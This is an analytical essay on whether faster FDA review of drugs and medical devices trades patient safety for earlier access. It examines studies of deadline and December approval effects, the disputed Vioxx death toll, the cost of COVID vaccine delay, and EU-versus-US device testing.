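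The last few weeks of a review may matter so much, long after the trials have finished, because that is when reviewers usually settle the label. The label tells doctors what dose to give, which patients to keep off the drug and what to watch for. In a 2003 survey by federal inspectors, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and were rushing to finalize labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that the agency was less likely to take a drug to an advisory committee once it had deadlines, and less likely still if it approved the drug just before a deadline, though the second difference was statistically significant in only one of their two models. If this explanation is right, the typical mistake is to leave a warning off the label of a drug that the FDA was right to approve.

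The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also criticized the second paper. *Time Enough for Safety* says that it left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. When they fixed both problems, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. All three then worked on another FDA study, which *FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017) summarizes. The study covered more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997. Eleven left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings, but how close to its deadline the FDA had approved a drug did not help predict either outcome.

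Eleven withdrawals are too few to rule out a deadline effect, just as they were too few to establish one firmly in 2008. The FDA officials also concluded that regulators can't discern such safety problems during a review, and so might be unable to avoid them with the data they now get. But the officials had tested only factors that are easy to count, such as the size of the trials, so their analysis would miss a reviewer's unresolved worry about one patient's liver tests.

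A deadline effect is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if it is real, it would be an odd reason to lengthen all reviews. The obvious remedy would be to let reviewers who still have doubts take a few more weeks without the agency losing its fees.

### The December surge

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug approvals surge in December in the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 21% of 4,871 approvals elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Regulators have no official reason to approve more drugs in December. Their formal deadlines run from the date of each application and differ from country to country, and the FDA reports its output by a fiscal year that ends in September.

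Approvals also cluster in the last ten days of each month. They rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and the week before Lunar New Year in Asia, but neither holiday has that effect in the other place. The paper suggests that officials are finishing pending work before a break. These surges allow a test of hurried review that covers far more drugs than Carpenter's and doesn't depend on PDUFA.

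To see whether the December drugs were more dangerous, the study counted reports of suspected reactions in the American and European databases, comparing drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. December drugs had about 20% more reports. Drugs approved in the last ten days of a month also had more reports, roughly 24% more in the United States and 8% more in Europe. December drugs had even more reports in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December.

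The authors checked several other explanations:

- **Popularity.** A drug that more people take will produce more reports. Adjusting for the number of American prescriptions left the result in place.
- **Difficult drugs.** Officials might save hard cases for the end of the year. But December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or their biological target, and there was no sign that they had spent unusually long under review.
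- **Tactical companies.** A company with a risky drug might time its application so that the decision fell in a busy December. Drugs whose deadlines fell in December had no more reports than other drugs. The excess appeared only among drugs that the FDA actually approved then.

The last check is the most persuasive of the three because it separates drugs that were due in December from those that officials pushed through.

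There are still reasons for doubt. With the full set of disease and year controls, the American estimate for December is barely distinguishable from zero. The margins of error are also probably too narrow, because a drug with several uses appears in the data once for each disease, and they account for similarities between drugs for the same disease but not for this repetition. Drugs that the FDA approved in the week before Thanksgiving had well over twice as many reports as others, which seems too large a difference for a long weekend to explain.

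Lunar New Year was meant to be a control, since American officials have no reason to rush that week and drugs approved then should not have more safety reports than others. That holds when all reports are counted. But in the appendix, which counts only serious reactions or deaths in the United States, drugs from that week have about 65% more reports than others, a statistically significant difference. Either some other factor is at work in late January, or a few drugs with many reports can produce a result like this by chance. The December finding is based on many more drugs than these single-week results, so a few drugs are less likely to have produced it by chance, though they still could have.

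Cohen and colleagues also estimated how many deaths the rush causes. Officials in the United States and the EU approve about 77 drugs each December, and a drug approved at another time receives about 1,200 reports. A 20% increase for the December drugs therefore adds about 18,500 reports. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Under other assumptions, the estimate rises to as many as 9,000.

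The paper describes its estimate as rough. Nobody has verified that the drugs caused the reported deaths, though doctors don't report most reactions. The estimate also assumes that officials would still have approved every December drug, but with better labels and dosing advice.

"Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems" also doesn't claim that the year-end rush makes the public worse off. The study couldn't measure how many patients the drugs helped, and if regulators are generally too cautious, less careful review in December might bring them closer to the right standard. Still, it would make little sense to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to come up at the end of the year. The paper suggests limiting approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous eleven, or holding year-end approvals for a second review in January. The second option would delay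 some drugs by only a few weeks.

Officials in a hurry could finish a review just as quickly by rejecting the drug, so hurry doesn't explain why they approve it. The paper points out that people judge regulators by the number of drugs they approve. A rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

### Shorter reviews overall

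The deadline and December studies examine when a review ended, while two other studies from 2008 examine how long it took. People usually cite the latter two as contradicting each other.

*The risk we bear* (Olson 2008) studied new drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, when the average review time fell from 31 months to under 17. A ten-month shorter review was associated with 12% more serious reactions, 11% more hospitalizations and 11% more deaths in the first two years, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that helped fund the research. That is about 37 extra serious reports per drug, including six deaths, averaged over 310 drugs. The fee program itself made little difference once review speed was accounted for.

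Grabowski and Wang used the same FDA database for nearly the same years and found no significant link between review time and reports of serious reactions. They said Olson's earlier papers had reached a different result because those papers left out launch lag and whether the drug carried a boxed warning from the start. But Olson's 2008 paper includes both and still finds the link, so something else must explain the difference.

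| | Olson | Grabowski and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs studied | 310, approved 1990–2001 | 293, approved 1992–2002 |
| Measure of how many people used each drug | Federal household survey | Commercial sales data, including hospitals |
| Serious reports per drug per year | about 156 | 60 |
| Serious reports if review is 10 months shorter | 12% more | about 6% more (plausible range: 2% fewer to 15% more) |
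| Reports of death if review is 10 months shorter | 11% more | about 11% more |

The last two figures for Grabowski and Wang are percentages we converted from the version of their model that measures review time in plain months. The two studies hardly conflict. Both point toward somewhat more reports after shorter reviews, and Olson's 12% is well within the range consistent with Grabowski and Wang's data. They differ mostly in whether chance could explain the increase.

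The two studies also counted different reports and sampled different drugs, which would affect their results. Olson has more than twice as many serious reports per drug, so the studies can't have counted the same ones. Grabowski and Wang included only reports in which a health professional named the drug as a suspect. Olson's sample includes more of the very slow reviews from before 1992, which makes the effect of review speed easier to detect.

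The result also depends on how review time is measured. Grabowski and Wang preferred a logarithmic scale, which treats a cut from 40 months to 20 as equal to a cut from ten to five. On that scale, the link with deaths is no longer statistically significant, and they suspect that a few unusual drugs produced it. One such drug, the abortion pill Mifeprex, spent 54 months in a politically charged review. Because a patient takes it once, it had by far the most serious reports per pill sold. When Grabowski and Wang dropped the drugs that companies had submitted before PDUFA, the estimated effect of review time shrank almost to nothing, but the range around the estimate was wide enough to be consistent with either side's view.

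Launch lag had a clearer effect. A drug that reached the United States a year after its first launch elsewhere had about 20 fewer serious reports a year than one that Americans received first. A year of use by patients abroad produces information that review alone doesn't.

For a patient, getting a drug ten months sooner might be worth a 12% increase in reports of serious reactions. Olson also makes this point, and the value of earlier access varies greatly from drug to drug.

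### Quick review and thin evidence

Some drugs reach patients sooner because companies have tested them less. Under the accelerated approval program, which also dates from 1992, a company can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a company can show that a cancer drug stops tumors from growing, which takes years less than showing that patients live longer. Priority review, by contrast, shortens only the FDA's review and doesn't change what evidence is required.

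In a rough comparison using Grabowski and Wang's data, the 27 accelerated approvals had about 5.9 serious reports per million units sold (a unit being, for example, one tablet or ampoule) in their first year of sales. Other priority drugs had 2.6 and standard drugs had 1.6. The typical accelerated drug spent seven months in review and the typical priority drug spent eight, so review time can hardly explain why accelerated drugs had more than twice the rate of reports that other priority drugs had.

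Thin evidence might explain the safety problems with accelerated drugs, but so might confounding, because many of these drugs treat cancer or AIDS. The FDA also knew about many of the dangers in advance. It put a boxed warning on 44% of the accelerated drugs at approval, compared with 24% of priority drugs and 5% of standard ones. It knew that the breast cancer drug Herceptin could cause heart failure, but approved it in under five months because it offered an important advance for women with a particular type of tumor. Each later report of heart failure counts as an adverse event in the statistics, even though the reviewers knew about the risk when they approved the drug.

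The same problem affects a figure reported by Mezher, that priority drugs were three and a half times as likely as standard ones to receive a new boxed warning after approval. The FDA officials who found this note that doctors accept more risk in drugs for serious conditions. Drugs for rare diseases provide a check, because they are a narrower group. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers 1999 to 2018, found that those with priority review had more serious safety events in a simple comparison, but that priority review was not an independent predictor when all the approval factors were analyzed together. The two independent predictors were a boxed warning at approval and long-term use. Drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were about eight times as likely to have a serious safety event at any given time, and drugs for long-term use were 2.7 times as likely.

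The figure for long-term use is consistent with the trials being the weak point. Trials rarely follow patients for as long as they will eventually take such a drug, and a more careful review can't supply the missing data. Grabowski and Wang looked for signs that novel drugs were safer after longer reviews and found none. For these drugs, another six months of trials would probably improve safety more than another six months of review. The FDA can also approve a drug and require the company to keep testing it, or restrict its use to certain specialists in the meantime.

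### Decisions in one to two months

The FDA's national priority voucher program offered decisions in one to two months, much faster than under PDUFA. The FDA counted the time from the company's final submission, so reviewers could begin reading parts of the application sent in earlier before the count started. The drug had to serve one of five national priorities. Some were medical, such as treating a disease that had no good therapy. Others, such as affordable prices and manufacturing in the United States, had nothing to do with how hard the drug was to assess.

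The FDA's scientists made a recommendation, a panel of senior officials discussed it, and the relevant part of the agency made the final decision under the usual legal standards. In a comment for a public hearing in June 2026, published by the consumer group CSPI (2026), critics still objected that the timeline was dangerous to consumers and that the program made the choice of drugs political.

The FDA awarded the first nine vouchers in October 2025 and announced the first approval that December, according to its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than usual.

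These approvals can't yet show whether such fast reviews are safe. Companies withdrew about 3.5% of the drugs in Carpenter's 2008 sample. At that rate, the most likely number of withdrawals among 12 drugs is zero, and even if the vouchers tripled the risk, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing none. The oldest approval is also less than a year old, and safety problems often take longer to emerge. Some of the products were easier cases, such as a higher dose of semaglutide, a drug that millions of people had already taken. Others were new kinds of treatment, including the first gene therapy for inherited deafness and a pill that lowers cholesterol in a way only injections had done before.

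On November 12, 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the program. McGovern writes that the agency hadn't awarded a voucher since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May, and that one source said FDA leaders had told companies the program wasn't going ahead. The two most recent approvals bypassed the special panel. One, for a pancreatic cancer drug, took about as long as promising cancer drugs usually take under the FDA's existing fast procedures. The Department of Health and Human Services disputes the report, saying that the pilot is continuing and that the FDA is using comments from the June hearing to refine it. Career scientists at the FDA have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the program.

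## What patients lose while a drug waits for approval

When the FDA approves drugs quickly, some patients recover sooner or live longer, and a count of the injuries from those drugs leaves out these gains. Economists have tried to estimate the gains since the early 1970s. Their estimates range from a few percent of drug spending to tens of trillions of dollars, and much of the difference comes from their assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

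### Late drugs and missing drugs

Before 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected. The 1962 law ended this automatic approval and required proof that a drug worked. Patients could then lose out if a useful drug reached them later, or if a company decided it was no longer worth developing.

To study the drugs that never appeared, Peltzman (1973) compared the number of new American drugs with past trends and with the number in Britain. Mulligan reports that American introductions fell 54% relative to British ones. Peltzman also looked at sales to judge whether the missing drugs would have been any good. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned better. Sales should then have lasted longer once the FDA was screening out the useless drugs, but they did not.

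This test assumes that doctors find out when a drug doesn't work. After 1962, the National Academy of Sciences reviewed drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone, and by 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years, so steady sales are poor evidence about which drugs the law kept off the market.

Critics also doubted that the law had caused the whole decline. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and FDA officials maintained that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from other causes. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. So American law was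 not the only cause, but the American decline was about twice as steep.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, popularized the term "drug lag". He compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 in nine areas of medicine. Of the drugs that both countries eventually got, about twice as many appeared first in Britain as in the United States. Of the drugs available in only one of the countries, Britain had nearly four times as many.

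A count like this treats every extra drug as a gain. Wardell also estimated that practolol, a heart drug in the class called beta-blockers, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Trials later showed that other beta-blockers prevented deaths after heart attacks without these effects. Americans were therefore harmed by the delay in getting beta-blockers, though they avoided practolol's side effects.

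The lag has since largely reversed. The United States is now first to approve about 70% of new medicines, while in 1992 other countries were first to approve 70%, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, credits the 1992 user-fee law for the change. Launch lag is therefore a smaller part of the American debate than it was in Wardell's day, and critics now complain more about how long trials take.

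### From months saved to years of life

In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues made the best-known attempt to weigh the benefits of faster drug review against its harms. They first estimated how much time the user-fee law had saved, using 662 drugs that companies submitted between late 1979 and 2002. Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before the law. The decline accelerated to 9% or 10% a year in the law's first five years and then slowed to about 5%. They used these trends to predict how long each drug's approval would have taken without the law.

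They had sales figures for 284 of the drugs and projected them over 15 years on patent. Without the law, each drug's sales would have started later. A dollar received later is worth less, and at a discount rate of 3% a year the delay would have cut the value of all these sales from $1,149 billion to $1,134 billion. The difference is only 1.3%, consistent with sales starting about five months sooner on average.

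This method may underestimate what patients lose from a delay, because it assumes that a late drug still gets its full 15 years of sales. The gains to patients who use the drug at the end then partly offset the losses to those who miss it at the start. In reality, a better drug might replace it on the same date whether or not it was delayed, so the delay would shorten the total time it was in use.

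Sales are not the same as benefit, so the next step was to work out who gained what. After deducting production costs, which they put at 20% of sales, and the fees, Philipson and colleagues estimated that companies gained $11 billion. Patients gain the difference between what a drug is worth to them and what they pay, which economists call consumer surplus. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers considered two cases:

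- If a company charges everyone the same price, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, patients gain half as much as the company while the drug is on patent. They gain much more when cheap generic copies arrive. Patients' total gain is $19 billion, and the combined gain is $31 billion after rounding.
- If a company can charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, patients gain nothing until the patent expires. Their total gain is $7 billion, and the combined gain is $18 billion.

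Finally, they divided these totals by $100,000, a common value for one year of life, and got 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. This range is a dollar amount converted into life-years, though people often quote it as a count based on patients who lived longer. It also includes company profits, which make up about a third of the higher figure and more than half of the lower one. Excluding profits, the gain to patients was equivalent to 70,000 to 190,000 life-years.

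To estimate the harm, the researchers looked at the nine drugs that companies had submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons, including one that returned with restrictions. The FDA's database of spontaneous reports contained 3,252 deaths among people taking these drugs. Using the age and sex of those who died, the researchers calculated a loss of 55,601 years of life.

Philipson and colleagues called this an extreme upper bound because they assumed that every reported death was caused by the drug, that the nine drugs had helped nobody, and that the FDA would never have approved any of them without the law. They also assumed that the people who died would otherwise have had an average lifespan. Even with these assumptions, the gain was at least three times the loss.

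That margin depends on the dollar value assigned to a life-year. When the researchers used $300,000 instead, the gain fell to between 60,000 and 103,333 life-years, while the loss stayed the same. At the low end of that range, the gain and the loss are almost equal. The calculation also leaves out about 16,000 people whom the reports describe as hospitalized but not killed.

The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated the combined gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. The small changes in this estimate matter much less than a problem with the figures for deaths.

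### Counting the Vioxx deaths again

Spontaneous reports leave out most of the harm, so they can't provide an upper bound. Merck's arthritis painkiller Vioxx accounts for only 1,349 of the reported deaths, but doctors seldom had reason to blame it for a heart attack.

In 2005, David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital system in California, to compare heart attacks among people taking Vioxx with those among people taking other painkillers. Applying the extra risk to prescriptions across the country, they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. If 44% of these were fatal, as they assumed, Vioxx killed between 38,720 and 61,600 people.

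In Philipson's data, people who died from Vioxx lost an average of 16.2 years of life. The total changes greatly if we apply that figure to the new estimate and keep the figures for the other eight drugs the same.

| Source of the Vioxx deaths | Deaths | Life-years lost to Vioxx | Life-years lost to all nine drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the FDA | 1,349 | 21,815 | 55,601 |
| Graham's estimate, low | 38,720 | 627,264 | 661,050 |
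| Graham's estimate, high | 61,600 | 997,920 | 1,031,706 |

Even the low estimate for Vioxx alone is about twice the largest gain Philipson and colleagues found from approving every drug in their sample faster. If that estimate is right, the reports included about one in 29 Vioxx deaths.

Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official at the time, disputed Graham's estimate, saying that these were "not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions. She was right that nobody could name the victims, but nobody could name the people behind the 180,000 life-years on the other side either, and Graham's model at least started from patients' medical records.

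The estimate could also be far too high without changing the result. At $100,000 per life-year, with both gains and losses discounted to 1992, about 23,000 deaths from Vioxx would cancel the largest estimated gain, and about 12,000 would cancel the smaller gain in the 2005 version. People who had heart attacks on Vioxx may have been less healthy than others their age. But even if each of them lost only eight years instead of 16, the low estimate would still be almost 310,000 life-years, about the same as the largest estimated gain.

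### Whether a slower review would have stopped Vioxx

A stronger objection is that these deaths count against fast review only if a slower review would have prevented them. Philipson and colleagues assumed that it would have, deliberately favoring the law's critics. If the gains had still exceeded the losses under that assumption, that would have been good evidence for the law. With the larger death toll, the gains no longer exceed the losses, but this doesn't prove that the law was harmful, because the assumption was not meant to be realistic.

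Philipson's figures imply that without the law, drugs would have gone on sale an average of five months later. Vioxx was on sale for about 64 months. If it had been delayed by five months and Merck had still withdrawn it on the same date, roughly 8% of the deaths would have been prevented, or 3,000 to 4,800. That is 49,000 to 78,000 life-years. Even after adding every reported death from the other eight drugs, the total is below the lowest published estimate of the life-years gained from faster approval.

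However, the law may have affected Vioxx more than the average drug. Merck applied in November 1998, and the FDA approved the drug the following May. The median drug submitted in the five years or so before the law took almost 24 months to be approved. At that pace, Vioxx would have gone on sale 18 months later. The delay would have spared up to 28% of its victims, or about 180,000 to 280,000 life-years, which is close to the whole estimated gain from the law. The true share would probably be smaller, because sales took time to build up.

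The extra 18 months would have extended the review until November 2000. Reviewers could then also have considered a trial in about 8,000 arthritis patients, whose results Merck learned in March 2000. In that trial, people taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as people taking naproxen, an older painkiller.

But the FDA might well have approved the drug anyway. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the FDA, which had the results, let Vioxx stay on sale and added information about the heart risk to its label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo also found more heart attacks. The most likely effect of a slower review is that Vioxx would have carried a warning from its first day on sale. The number of lives saved would have depended on how many doctors heeded the warning.

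Vioxx also had benefits, which the calculation counts as zero. It caused fewer ulcers and less stomach bleeding than older painkillers, so some patients would have had these problems without it.

### The price of six months without a COVID vaccine

The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 had an enormous benefit and almost no good substitutes. In March, the head of the US government's infectious disease institute told the Senate that a vaccine would take at least 12 to 18 months. The FDA authorized Pfizer's nine months later, on December 11, and Moderna's the following week.

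Mulligan estimates the harm to Americans if they had waited another six months for a COVID vaccine. The simplest version assumes 500,000 COVID deaths a year without a vaccine and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, so a half-year delay leads to 225,000 more deaths. Mulligan values each life lost at $2.1 million, for a total of about $470 billion. That value per life is roughly a fifth of what American economists would normally use, because the people who died of COVID had on average only about 4.1 years of good health left, compared with 19.1 for the general population.

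This version leaves out how people behave while they wait. They stay home, close schools and put off medical appointments, which prevents some deaths but causes other losses. Mulligan makes another estimate that includes these losses. If vaccines raise private production by 3% to 10% and reduce the deaths that actually occur by one to two thirds, a six-month delay costs between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion, mostly from lost activity rather than deaths. Because the percentages are assumptions rather than measurements, the estimate is better evidence that the cost was huge than of its exact size.

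Mulligan estimates the value of vaccines that turned out to work. The estimate doesn't subtract anything for the chance that a faster process would let through a bad vaccine, which a regulator in the summer of 2020 would have had to consider.

Most of the time saved did not come from accepting small trials, though. The two vaccines' main trials together enrolled more than 70,000 people. Operation Warp Speed, the $20 billion federal program, supported mass manufacturing during development so that doses would be ready when the FDA decided. Companies and the government risked money on vaccines that might have failed, but they avoided months of delay that would have produced no new safety information. By the end of December, manufacturers had distributed at least 14 million doses in the United States.

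### A year that is worth $10 trillion

Philipson has since made a much larger claim in a 2026 report, *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*. Macias (2026), in *FDA delays cost Americans trillions and slow lifesaving drugs, new report says*, refers to several authors but names only Philipson, a former acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The advocacy arm of Unleash Prosperity, which Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* describes as a free-market policy group, published the report.

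The report values getting drugs and medical devices to patients one to six years earlier at $10 trillion to $49 trillion. *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation* (Philipson, 2026) explains the main assumption, which is that medical products are worth about 15 times their price to the people who use them. Americans spent about $676 billion on these products in 2024, after discounts. Multiplying that by 15 gives $10.1 trillion, almost exactly the report's estimate for one year.

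The gain from a one-year speedup appears to equal a full year's benefit from every medical product on the American market. Most of those products are already on sale, and faster approval can't bring them forward, so a gain of this size could build up only over many years, as new products replaced old ones.

The 15 is also far higher than any estimate in the 2005 paper, where patients gained at most 40 cents for each dollar of sales while a drug was on patent. The true figure may be between the two, since the older method would put a low value on a cheap drug that saves lives. But a large part of the jump from billions to trillions comes from using 15.

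The sum that Philipson outlines has no term for added harm, and neither Fox article mentions one. Philipson argues that the reforms would shorten the trials that test whether a product works, and that they would apply to products "already proven safe". This is a weak reason for leaving harm out, because researchers often find out that a drug is dangerous during trials of its effectiveness. Early safety tests are small and short, and both trials that exposed the dangers of Vioxx were large studies of whether it had some additional benefit, such as preventing ulcers.

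The sum also doesn't account for more useless products reaching the market. The figure of 15 describes products on a market where the FDA demands proof that they work. With less proof, more products would not work, and patients would pay for those and perhaps skip a better treatment. Unleash Prosperity's *Hooray! FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* (2026) says that faster approval could save hundreds of millions of years of life. Dividing $10 trillion to $49 trillion by $100,000 gives 100 million to 490 million, so this figure looks like another conversion from dollars.

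The FDA is already asking for fewer trials. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the number of studies behind each new drug approval declined steadily from 2016 to 2024. Since 2017, the most common number has been one. In June 2026, the FDA confirmed in draft guidance that one good late-stage trial, with supporting evidence, will generally be enough. This will save companies a lot of time, but valuing that time also requires estimating what the missing trial would have found.

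### A few products decide the total

Philipson and colleagues calculated that faster review was worth $62 million to $109 million for the average drug, in 1992 dollars. On Graham's low estimate, Vioxx alone did about $48 billion of harm in the same dollars. That equals the gain from speeding up 440 to 770 average drugs, more than the 284 in Philipson's sample. An agency could decide correctly on almost every drug and still do more harm than good if it made one mistake on a drug that millions of people took.

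Approving a harmful drug can do as much damage as delaying a useful one. In Mulligan's simplest estimate, a six-month delay to the vaccines would have caused 225,000 deaths, which amount to about 920,000 lost years of good health. Vioxx users lost between 630,000 and a million years of life. The units differ slightly, because Mulligan's source discounts future years and adjusts them for illness, but the two losses are roughly the same size.

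Average figures for the harm caused by delay are therefore a poor guide to any particular drug. Regulators can't know beforehand which drug will prove as dangerous as Vioxx, but they know roughly what patients will use in the meantime, how many people are likely to take the new drug and for how long. For a vaccine in a pandemic, or a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment, every month of delay does serious harm, so a fairly high risk of hidden harm may be worth accepting. Most patients lose little by waiting for a painkiller that works about as well as existing ones, while a small added risk of heart attacks can kill tens of thousands. The few who can't take the older drugs safely could have it first. The FDA gave Vioxx a priority review, and doctors then prescribed it to millions of people who could have taken something else.

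## Medical devices: longer testing and limited first use

The case for waiting is stronger for implants than for most drugs, because a patient can't simply stop using an implant. Yet companies have often tested implants on only a few hundred people, and sold some without any clinical study. Regulators can require longer trials before a device goes on sale, or surgeons can begin with a few patients and see how they do. The effect of longer trials is fairly easy to study, because for many years Europe and the United States required different amounts of testing for the same devices.

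### The same devices under two sets of rules

Between 2005 and 2010, a company that wanted to sell a high-risk device in the EU took it to a notified body, a commercial organization that a member state had authorized to assess devices. The company usually needed only a small, cheap trial to satisfy the notified body that the device was safe and performed as intended. It could then put a CE mark on the device and sell it in every member state.

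The FDA also wanted evidence that the riskiest devices were effective, through a process called premarket approval. That generally meant randomized trials with thousands of patients. But many devices reached Americans by an easier route, called 510(k), which requires only that a device be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Companies using it typically need laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study.

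*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that received CE marks in those years. The FDA also approved 206 of them, 77 before Europe did and 129 afterwards. By January 2016, safety alerts or recalls had affected 11 of the 77 devices approved first in the US (14%) and 62 of the other 232 (27%). After adjustment for device type, company size and other differences, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.2. For recalls alone the ratio was 4.6, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA are at higher risk*.

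Weaker testing may explain the extra safety alerts, but the order of approval is only a rough guide to how much testing a device had. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that the typical gap between European and American approval was 36.3 months for devices that needed a new premarket approval, but only one month for those that took the 510(k) route. A device approved in Europe only a month earlier had probably had much the same testing. Of the devices approved in both places, 21% needed a new premarket approval and 40% took the 510(k) route. OrthoBuzz (2016), a blog for orthopedic surgeons, points out that the FDA approved orthopedic devices faster than European regulators did.

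Hwang and colleagues suggest that Europeans were getting products at an earlier stage of development. A company that spends three years on an American trial has three years to correct its design, partly by learning from its European patients. So the wait could make American patients safer even if the trial found no problems.

Longer observation is a less likely explanation, because the method behind the 2.9 figure accounts for how long each device had been on sale. Uneven scrutiny, if it affected the count, probably lowered it. The FDA published more safety information than European authorities did, so a fault in a device sold only in Europe was more likely to go unrecorded.

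Companies' decisions about where to launch are harder to adjust for. The 232 devices include 103 that were not approved in the United States during the study. Some of these might have failed an American trial, and others may have belonged to companies that never applied. The devices that Americans got first had only 11 alerts and recalls, so the true difference could also be much smaller or larger than threefold.

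Earlier comparisons had reached opposite conclusions. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) reports that the Boston Consulting Group found no difference in recalls among devices sold in both regions. The FDA responded by listing 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not. Four had seriously harmed patients, and the FDA said the other eight would not have met its standard for effectiveness. Both findings could be right, because a study of devices approved in both regions can't show the benefit of rejecting a device. But the FDA chose its own examples, so they don't show how often a rejection protects people.

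Outsiders could rarely check the original tests. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that Heneghan and colleagues asked manufacturers for the evidence behind 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain, and only four manufacturers provided it.

### What a longer stent trial is worth

Americans waited longer for new heart devices because the United States required more testing. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 heart devices that were new to the European market. Only seven had FDA approval, and the lag between European and American approval was three to seven years.

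Grennan and Town studied whether such a wait was worthwhile for coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. They used monthly prices and quantities from 788 hospitals in the United States and five European countries from 2004 to 2013.

| | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on the market at one time | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
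| Typical number of trial patients | 1,313 | 280 |
| Typical total length of trials | 28 months | 19 months |

The figures for patients and trial length cover only stents with published trials. Stents sold in both markets reached the United States an average of 10 months later, or 17 months later for the more advanced drug-coated stents.

European doctors could choose between stents that were undergoing American trials and stents that were not, which made it possible to compare the two. Use of both kinds varied by a similar amount when they first appeared, which suggests that doctors were about equally unsure of them. As the trials went on, use of the stents being tested became steadier and increased, while use of the other stents showed neither change. Grennan and Town conclude that doctors learned from the trials and valued the information.

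They also found that doctors learned practically nothing from using the stents in ordinary care. Nobody in Europe was systematically recording which patient got which stent and how that patient fared, so doctors would have learned little more from a slow rollout.

Grennan and Town then built a model to find the best trial length. A longer trial reduces the chance that a patient gets an inferior stent, but it also delays good stents and raises costs, so some companies decide not to sell their product. They estimated the value of each stent from how often doctors chose it. In the model, the combined benefit to patients and companies is greatest when trials last at least 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required. The margin of error is wide enough that American policy could already have been ideal. Europe could have increased the combined benefit by 3% to 7% by testing more.

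The best trial length is shorter when trials are expensive and longer when existing stents are already good, since patients then lose less by waiting. Greater precision can make the best length longer or shorter, because extending a trial is presumably a waste of time if it reveals very little, while a short trial is enough if it reveals a lot.

The study measures the value of knowing which stents work best, not how many accidents the longer trials prevented. Both regions already required evidence of safety. The study also relies on doctors' choices, which may not match what is best for patients, and it leaves out stents that companies never invented because trials were too expensive.

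In an average month, 49% of the stents that European doctors implanted were not yet on sale in the United States, and nearly half of those never went on sale there. These figures don't fit a claim as strong as the one Hwang made to TCTMD, drawing on Grennan's work, that European doctors essentially don't use a device until its trial results are available. If that were so, early approval would have exposed few people to danger.

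### Looser rules for older devices

The FDA has also relaxed its rules for particular types of device. It puts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices usually require premarket approval, Class II devices usually require a 510(k) application, and most makers of Class I devices only have to register their factories. In a survey of companies, the average cost of getting a device to market was $75 million through premarket approval and $24 million through a 510(k).

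*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it left alone. When the FDA moved a type from Class III to Class II, patents and new products increased by 140% or more. The number of new companies entering the market for a given type rose from about one per decade to about seven. Serious injuries showed no consistent change, although the preferred comparison suggested more hospitalizations. The FDA had made only 12 such changes on its own initiative, too few to rule out a real increase in harm.

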